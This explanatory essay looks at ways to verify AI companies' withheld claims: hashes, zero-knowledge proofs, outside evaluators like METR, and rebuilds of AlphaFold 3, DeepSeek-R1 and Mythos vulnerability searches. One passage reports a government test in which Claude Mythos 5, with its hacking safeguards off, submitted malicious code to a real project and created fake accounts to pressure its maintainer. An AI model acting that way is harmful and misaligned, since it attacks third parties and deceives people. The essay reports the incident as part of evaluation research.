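Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and gave technical details for a subset. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, software makers had not yet fixed over 99% of the flaws, and Anthropic published commitments to the hidden details. The commitments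 were SHA-3 hashes, which Anthropic promised to replace later with links to the details (Artificial Intelligence Pulse, 2026).

When Anthropic reveals a report that matches its hash, readers will know that the company had that exact report by April. They will also be able to test the flaw on an old copy of the software. Until then, the hash shows only that some text exists, which could describe a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake. Even after the company reveals the report, the hash will not show whether a model or a person found the flaw.

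A dishonest author can also make many commitments and reveal only the correct ones. Someone could publish hashes of 20 statements, each naming a different algorithm as weak, and reveal the right one once the weak algorithm is publicly known. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments there were, and should be suspicious if some remain unrevealed long after the danger has passed.

The statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in December contains no cryptographic commitment. Each company could have published a hash of its full findings without helping attackers, provided it added a random value to the findings before hashing them. The hash could have helped settle any later argument about what each company knew by that date.

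### Proving a claim about a secret

With a commitment, people can't check a claim until the author reveals the secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets them check it while the secret stays hidden. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

Suppose Ann tells Ben that she knows a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her secret number is 10, since 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. She can convince Ben without telling him the number:

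1. Ann picks a random number, say 20, and sends Ben the remainder of its square. Since 20² = 400 = 5 × 77 + 15, she sends 15.
2. Ben flips a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Ann sends him 20, and he checks that its square leaves 15.
4. If it lands tails, Ann multiplies 20 by her secret number and sends the remainder of 200, which is 46. Ben checks that 46² and 15 × 23 leave the same remainder. Both leave 37.

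If Ann were bluffing, she could prepare a first message that let her answer heads or one that let her answer tails, but not one that worked for both, because anyone who has both answers can work out the secret number from them. She would fail about half the time. If they repeat the exchange 20 times, with a new random number each time, a bluffer has about one chance in a million of passing every round.

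Ben learns nothing that helps him find the secret. On heads he sees only a random number, and on tails he sees the secret mixed with a random number he does not know. With a number as small as 77 he could find the secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

*How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* explains that many of the systems now used to check hidden calculations began as exchanges like this one. To publish a proof that anyone can check, these systems replace Ben's coin with a hash of Ann's messages. Programmers can also prove much more general claims. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or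 1 and 4.

In March 2026, Google used this kind of proof for a dangerous result. Babbush and Neven, two of its directors, announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography behind Bitcoin with about a twentieth of the hardware people had expected. The estimate depended on two new quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer to carry out. Google discussed the work with the US government and kept the circuits secret.

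The secret input to Google's proof was a circuit, and the program was a simulator that tested it. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits (units of quantum memory) and the operations. If a circuit gave wrong answers on one input in a thousand, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be

0.999⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00012,

or about 1 in 8,000.

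The proof covered only one step of the attack, which a quantum computer would have to repeat many times. Google also estimated that the whole attack would take a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, but the proof did not cover that estimate, which depends on assumptions about hardware nobody has built.

Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, thought this was a reasonable approach to "a disclosure problem that has no good precedent". In a mailing-list discussion, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), the consultant Marin Ivezic called the proof an "arguably stronger form of verification than traditional peer review" for this type of claim.

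Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's checker and seemed to beat both of Google's circuits.

| | Google's circuit with fewest gates | Google's circuit with fewest qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Toffoli gates (the most expensive operations) | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

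The company had found mistakes in Google's simulator. One let a circuit carry out Toffoli gates without adding them to the count, and another allowed steps impossible on a quantum computer. The forged circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. The zero-knowledge proof correctly showed that the program had run as written, but the program did not measure what Google thought it did. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims still stood. If Google had published the circuits, other experts could have counted the gates without relying on the simulator.

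The circuits did not stay secret for long either. By June, André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria had published circuits that needed about 1% more qubits than Google's and about 11% fewer Toffoli gates. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) quotes Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, as saying in response, "We should just publish openly." Gidney said that the main technique was already in one of the team's earlier papers, and that announcing a secret solution had drawn attention to the problem and revealed that it could be solved. Ivezic, who had defended the proof in April, now agreed with Gidney.

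Google's experience is a warning for anyone who wants such a proof of the December discoveries. The companies would have to state publicly what they were proving. That would probably mean naming the algorithm, so other researchers would know where to look. If the companies do name it, there may be a simpler test. For a practical attack on encryption, outsiders could create a new key, give the company the public half and ask it to find the secret half. A correct answer would show that the attack works without showing how. For an attack too slow to run, a company could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a hidden Lean proof had passed a checker.

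Neither test would show whether a model or a person found the attack, or after how many attempts.

### Relying on a government's word

A government can confirm much more than these mathematical methods can. Its experts can read the attack, judge how dangerous it is and inspect the model's logs without publishing anything. But readers cannot repeat these checks, so they have to trust the experts' skill and the government's motives.

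Agencies that protect codes often also break them, and they have kept secrets for different reasons at different times. In the 1970s, the NSA helped IBM design DES, the US encryption standard of the time, and the reasons for some of the design choices stayed secret. Many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later revealed that the designers had known about this kind of attack since 1974. They had strengthened DES against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept quiet to avoid revealing the method.

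Trust turned out badly in another case. In 2006, NIST, the US standards agency, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the design could have a secret key that let them predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

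The NSA and the NCSC have less obvious reason to mislead people about the December discoveries, since both want organisations to adopt stronger cryptography. They may have more reason to say little about which older systems are vulnerable, because they could use the same weaknesses to spy on other countries. Confirmation from cryptographers outside government would avoid that conflict of interest. CIRG had two weeks to study the lattice results before the public saw them, but sharing the December discoveries with its 21 members would increase the risk of a leak.

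## Outside evaluators with private access to unreleased models

AI companies also let outside evaluators read internal documents, question staff or test a model before its release. The evaluators then publish a report. Readers may learn things from it that the company had not told them, but they have to rely on the evaluators' interpretation of evidence that they cannot see themselves.

### Choosing an evaluator and agreeing the terms

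An AI company usually chooses its own evaluators, because nobody can test its unreleased models without its permission. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named three it was working with in October: METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for its income, but the two companies announced a large business partnership in December 2025, so Accenture has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

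What an evaluator can find out depends on the kind of access it has. An evaluator that can only read documents and ask questions can check whether the company's argument makes sense, but not whether the numbers are right. One with internal data can redo the calculations. One with access to the model can run its own tests, and one with the weights can retrain the model to look for abilities it doesn't normally show.

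METR has worked under several sets of terms. For a 2026 report on the risks from AI agents inside companies, it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed part of a report Anthropic wrote in August. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that by 20 October Anthropic had also given six METR staff equipment and desks in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions.

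| METR's work | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at four companies | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Each company approved which non-public evidence could appear, but could not edit the report |
| Review of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it altogether |
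| Team of six at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis but can require redactions |

Anthropic did not use its veto over the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, redacted nothing and kept their conclusions. Even so, a veto makes a favourable review less informative, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

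### How METR assessed Anthropic's progress

The most detailed example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to learn whether Anthropic's internal models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

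Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and together worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's internal use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

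METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year after / points gained per year before.

The answer was about 1.9 times as fast. A score that had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, would now be rising by 19.

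The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from other developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. In the example above, if the true rate before October 2025 was 13.6 points a year instead of 10, a later rate of 19 points a year would be a speed-up of only 1.4. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

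METR combined these figures with evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR said it would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The cause of the increase was harder to establish, though METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, which would mean the rate without AI's help would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic staff had no agreed view on this. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. Brinsa adds that a researcher who sets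 up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run or find that none of the experiments were worth doing.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say when material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

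Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar reason on X but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### What a reader can conclude

METR's work gave readers a more precise figure for how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than the company's public statements did. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report included a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that number, but "about two" would have been much more informative.

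METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and added that the company might already have crossed the early warning threshold in its safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but attributed this to what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones.

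METR's criticism is some evidence of its independence, since Anthropic could refuse to work with it again, a risk METR acknowledged. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The assessment is much weaker evidence on questions that depend on the data being correct and complete. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not measure their scores itself, and a mistake in Anthropic's testing could have carried over into METR's estimate. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Partway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities.

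Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster after October 2025, but less confident that the rate doubled. The 80% figure is the least certain because it was a guess. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers would have needed to see it to try to choose between them.

### The argument over what evaluators may publish

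In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

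The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that an evaluator who worked inside one company might take what they learned to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside rival companies at the same time. These concerns are reasonable, because an evaluator with enough access to judge a new training method would also know how to copy it.

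But a third person told Reuters that the same information can be necessary for judging a model's risks, and this leads to arguments and redactions. Experts were also concerned that the companies choose who examines them, Reuters reported. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic replied by acknowledging approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

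Redactions don't always cause a dispute. METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, both with and without redactions, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. The 2026 assessment was a harder case because the most useful evidence was about how Anthropic improves its models, which is what a competitor would most like to know.

The most developed argument for publishing more comes from Ajeya Cotra, an evaluator who worked on METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks readers should see enough evidence to form their own views on difficult scientific questions, without also having to trust the evaluators' judgement. Publishing this evidence would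 help other companies copy good safety practices, let scientists with different incentives join the discussion, and make it easier to spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

Cotra thinks her team came close to this standard in the Hugging Face investigation. They described their methods in an appendix but did not publish their prompts or code. The appendix may be enough for readers to follow the argument, but an economics journal with a data editor would have asked for more.

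Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If an evaluator publishes its test questions, other people can at least use them on the next public model.

### When a government tests the model

Governments have tested unreleased models since 2024. That August, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In December, the US institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release.

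The American team gave o1 a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 18 (45%), while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35%), a difference of only four challenges. The team had limited time, and the version of o1 it received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their software to help, but warned that a version better at using tools might solve more.

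OpenAI released o1 that month and the 40 challenges were already public, so others could run the same test. They could not use the exact version the government had tested, but a very different score would have given them a reason to ask why. The British team also used private challenges, which kept the answers out of future training data but prevented outsiders from repeating those tests.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since published a much more embarrassing result. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and the safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. When the institute replayed the situation, the model was no less likely to attack after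 being told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Two reports from organisations with different interests are better evidence than one. But a researcher with an ordinary account could not repeat the test because they could not turn off the safeguards.

### What the rules require companies to disclose

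On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of them as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

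Hiring an auditor does not by itself make any evidence public. How much is published will depend on the companies' contracts with their auditors, which were the subject of the talks Reuters described.

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model. They give most of the technical detail to the EU's AI Office when it asks, and officials have to protect trade secrets. The strictest rules normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used almost four times that many. Developers of models under these rules have to test for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

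Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test it. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the rules produce some public evidence but many more confidential filings.

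The EU AI Act's duties also leave a gap for some unreleased models, because they apply only to models that a company places on the EU market. According to the Act's preamble, a company's own model doesn't count as placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes, doesn't need it to provide a product or service to others, and doesn't affect people's rights with it. A model that its developer uses only to write proofs internally could meet these conditions.

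California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

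The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, but it makes much less information about them public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California exempts these summaries from its public records law. Even if they were public, they would be little help in checking a mathematical discovery by an unreleased model, because they cover catastrophic risks and not how often the model succeeds.

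### Audits and replications

Evaluations like METR's are more like financial audits than replications. A public company in the United States chooses and pays its own auditor, who examines private records and publishes an opinion. Investors can read the accounts but not the auditor's working papers, so they have to trust the auditor's judgment of the evidence, as readers of these evaluations have to trust the evaluator's.

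This arrangement has failed badly in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board can read auditors' working papers and punish firms for poor work.

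METR has no comparable powers over Anthropic, and nobody has them over METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

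Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But an evaluator can be useful without having power over a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that another of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the underlying staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. As long as METR can publish its findings, it can inform people who do have power over the company.

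A more basic problem is that AI evaluators have no settled way to measure how fast a company's research is going, while accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt. Cotra argues that companies' claims about risk are often too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend more time producing new evidence. Until there are accepted standards, another evaluator could examine the same files as METR and reasonably reach a different figure, as analysts in the SCORE project often did with social science data.

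Rivals can replicate a result without the original researchers' permission, and they have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. When physicists doubted Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, they built their own detectors. OpenAI has the expertise to challenge METR's estimate, but it can't see Anthropic's internal scores, and Anthropic redacted the evidence partly to keep it from companies like OpenAI.

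Anthropic could let a second evaluator analyse the same data without first seeing METR's answer. This would test METR's judgement while keeping the data private, though both evaluators would still rely on Anthropic's records. Outsiders can also run the benchmarks on each new model Anthropic releases and see whether the scores fit the trend METR described. This would independently check the speed-up, but not how much of it was due to AI.

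## Rebuilding a withheld system from the outside

If a company won't share its system, other researchers can build a similar one and see whether it performs as well. This tests the company's account of its method more directly than an evaluator's report does, but the builders need a fairly detailed description of the system. Without one, they can still try the same task with publicly available models.

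### Copies of AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Nature published a description of AlphaFold 3 that was detailed enough for several teams to build their own versions. It covered the parts of the network and the stages of training, and the most important training data came from a public archive of protein structures. But the teams had to write the code and clean the data themselves, and guess wherever the description was unclear or seemed wrong.

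One of these guesses was about a formula. AlphaFold 3 learns by removing random noise from the positions of atoms, and its training gives each example a weight that depends on the amount of noise, t. The outline gave the weight as

(t² + s²) / (t + s)²,

where s is 16 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that was building its own version, noticed that the earlier method behind this formula multiplied t and s in the denominator instead of adding them. With multiplication, an example with 1 ångström of noise counts about 128 times as much as one with 16. With addition, it counts less than twice as much. Without DeepMind's training code, outsiders can't look up which formula it used.

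Another start-up, Chai Discovery, released its version, Chai-1, in September 2024. A standard test called PoseBusters uses 428 known structures of proteins with a small molecule attached. Chai-1 placed the molecule within two ångströms of its true position in 77% of cases, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3, a difference of a few structures.

In *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues also reported accuracy on the level of AlphaFold 3. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, they built the model because only academic researchers could use systems like AlphaFold 3. The work took about four months. They trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 8.7 million examples in total. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 38 million, which took roughly four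 times as much computing time.

The MIT team credited part of this saving to its own changes to the design. Boltz-1 is therefore good evidence that the general approach in DeepMind's paper works, but not that the paper described everything DeepMind did or that every step was necessary.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, made a closer copy of AlphaFold 3 called *Protenix*. Its developers said they had clarified ambiguous steps and corrected typing errors in the published description. They released a new version on 5 February 2026, according to the project's page on PyPI, a public library of software. The Daily Pac's *ByteDance Releases Protenix-v1* (2026) describes it as matching AlphaFold 3's training data, size and computing power per prediction. If these are equal, a difference in accuracy is more likely to come from the method.

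A rebuilt system can also depend on the original. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes a rebuild of the previous system, AlphaFold 2, on 44 powerful chips. Training from scratch would have cost too much, so the team used DeepMind's weights to predict the structures of about 270,000 proteins and added these predictions to its training data. Boltz-1 later trained on the same predictions. Both projects still tested much of the published method, but neither showed that a team could get the same accuracy without DeepMind's earlier work.

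The copies allow research that the original doesn't. AlphaFold 3's weights were still available only from DeepMind in November 2026, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), but anyone can download those of Boltz-1. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) used Boltz-1 and two other public models to study how such networks work out a protein's shape.

### Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training

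People who wanted to copy DeepSeek-R1 had more to work with, because DeepSeek had published the weights and the main training technique. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes, it had also reported two approaches that failed early on, which could save others from trying them. But it had not released the training data or code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, says the best design for the training and its scoring system was still an open question.

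*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several of these projects. Open-R1, from Hugging Face, was an attempt to rebuild the whole process in public. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, applied the technique to a number puzzle. A model with 3 billion weights learned to try combinations, check them and correct itself, and the training cost less than $30. SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used 8,000 practice problems to train a model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 5 to 10 out of 30.

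A team at Sea AI Lab in Singapore later reached 13 out of 30 (43%) with a model of the same size. DeepSeek had reported 71% for R1-Zero, the version trained only with this technique, but R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion weights, so the lower scores are not evidence against DeepSeek's account. The technique also improved models that DeepSeek had not worked on, which supports that account.

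DeepSeek's technique worked, but the Singapore team also found a flaw in the company's explanation of it. R1-Zero's answers had grown longer during training, and DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. But the training formula divided each answer's penalty by its length, which discouraged long wrong answers less than short ones. A penalty of 0.6 comes to 0.006 per token in a 100-token answer, but only 0.0006 per token in a 1,000-token answer. When the team removed this division, wrong answers grew less and accuracy did not suffer, so part of the original growth had come from the formula.

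Another problem was that many of the copies started from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere trained one Qwen model with random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did not produce similar gains in Llama or OLMo models. A team that had tried only Qwen could easily have credited DeepSeek's technique with an improvement that came mostly from something already in the model. Alibaba hadn't published Qwen's training data, so the researchers couldn't search it for the cause.

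### Looking for the Mythos flaws with public models

The software flaws that Anthropic reported in April 2026 were a harder case because outsiders had neither the model's weights nor a description of its training, although they did have a description of the search. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that external researchers did not receive access to Claude Mythos Preview and could use only public models.

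Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described how they put a program on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run it and test its ideas. Each run focused on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most promising. For OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, they did about 1,000 runs for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

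Most outside tests used that flaw and another in a similar system, FreeBSD. The FreeBSD flaw is fairly simple. The program copies up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with room for 96, so up to 304 bytes spill into neighbouring memory. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. The system labels data with numbers that wrap around to zero after about 4 billion. An attacker can send a number so far out of range that it passes two comparisons that should never both be true, and the machine crashes.

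In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reported that all eight of the small, cheap models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding flaws. The models had a much easier task than Mythos, because Fort gave them only the faulty function and some background. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also told them to consider numbers wrapping around, but only one of the eight fully explained the flaw. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly called it safe every time.

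Other teams gave the models less information. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the whole file without hints. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had two models divide the file into pieces and then examined each piece separately. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran the most controlled test. They used the same prompts and tools for three models and six flaws, and judged every answer by hand.

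| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | The right file | 0 of 40 runs in full | 0 of 40 runs in full |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, in pieces | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | The right file or files | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |

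All these tests gave the public models the file to look in, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. But the public models were at a disadvantage in other ways. David and Gervais gave them only three runs per flaw and read-only tools, so they couldn't experiment as freely as Mythos. A model that finds a flaw in 10% of runs will miss it in all three about 73% of the time, and in all eight of Semgrep's runs about 43% of the time.

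The differences between the tests also matter more than the headlines suggested. Semgrep and Vidoc both used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, yet Semgrep reported failure and Vidoc reported mostly success. Vidoc divided the file into pieces, which probably explains much of the gap, since Semgrep's own results improved when it showed the models only the faulty function. But Vidoc's approach produces more answers to check. Its prompt for the FreeBSD flaw covered piece 30 of 42, and the company did not report how many false alarms came from the other 41.

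In the controlled test, David and Gervais called one of their models Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier in their methods section belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. If they ran the older model, its single success in 18 attempts is weak evidence of what the newer one could do.

In *System Over Model*, Fort then tried a cheap scanner that sent every file to a small model. Given the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. A scan of the whole FreeBSD core, about 35,000 files, left hundreds of possible flaws after automatic filtering. Fort's team reviewed the top 30 to 40, and some were real. All of this cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time. Fort did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

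These results support Fort's view that the software around a model matters a great deal. *Code-Augur* (2026) found the same with a different tool. On two sets of programs, that tool found 100 flaws with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, while Anthropic's coding tool found 80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's success with Mythos may therefore have come partly from its search procedure and budget, as well as from the model.

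Anthropic claimed the biggest advance in building working attacks, but none of the outside tests checked whether a public model could build one. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them on building attacks, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because the model's release came with up to $100 million in usage credits.

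A well-known test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave contrary evidence. Mythos found one minor flaw in it. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort said that AISLE's full system then found six more flaws in the corrected version. The essay itself argues that curl was an unusually hard target because so many people and AI tools had already checked it.

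Anthropic also said that it had not trained Mythos specifically for these skills and that they had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Outsiders cannot test that claim by rediscovering flaws, however many they find. Repeating these experiments with today's stronger public models would not settle the argument about ability either, because those models' training data may include descriptions of the flaws.

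### When rivals reach the same result

Sometimes two companies report the same finding without either trying to copy the other. Such a match is weaker evidence than a deliberate rebuild, because outsiders usually can't see how either company got its result. But it suggests that the result doesn't depend on a technique only one of them has.

Repeating a result provides stronger evidence when the two efforts are more independent. Employees move between AI companies and hear rumours, and the companies train their models on many of the same papers. People are also more willing to spend money looking for a solution when they know one exists. For these reasons, Claude Fable's repeat of some of OpenAI's August results was not fully independent.

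The two companies' cryptographic findings in December might be a better example, since both say they made them separately. But neither company named any algorithms, so readers can't tell whether they found the same weakness.

AISLE says it matched Anthropic on FreeBSD because each had found three flaws. The flaws were different, so the equal totals are evidence that both could find flaws in FreeBSD, but they do not confirm any particular result.

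### What fully open models make possible

Directly testing a claim about method means repeating the training with one part changed, which requires a fully open model. The best-known fully open models are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They also come with training logs and copies saved during training, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, which was written from inside the project. The largest has 32 billion weights.

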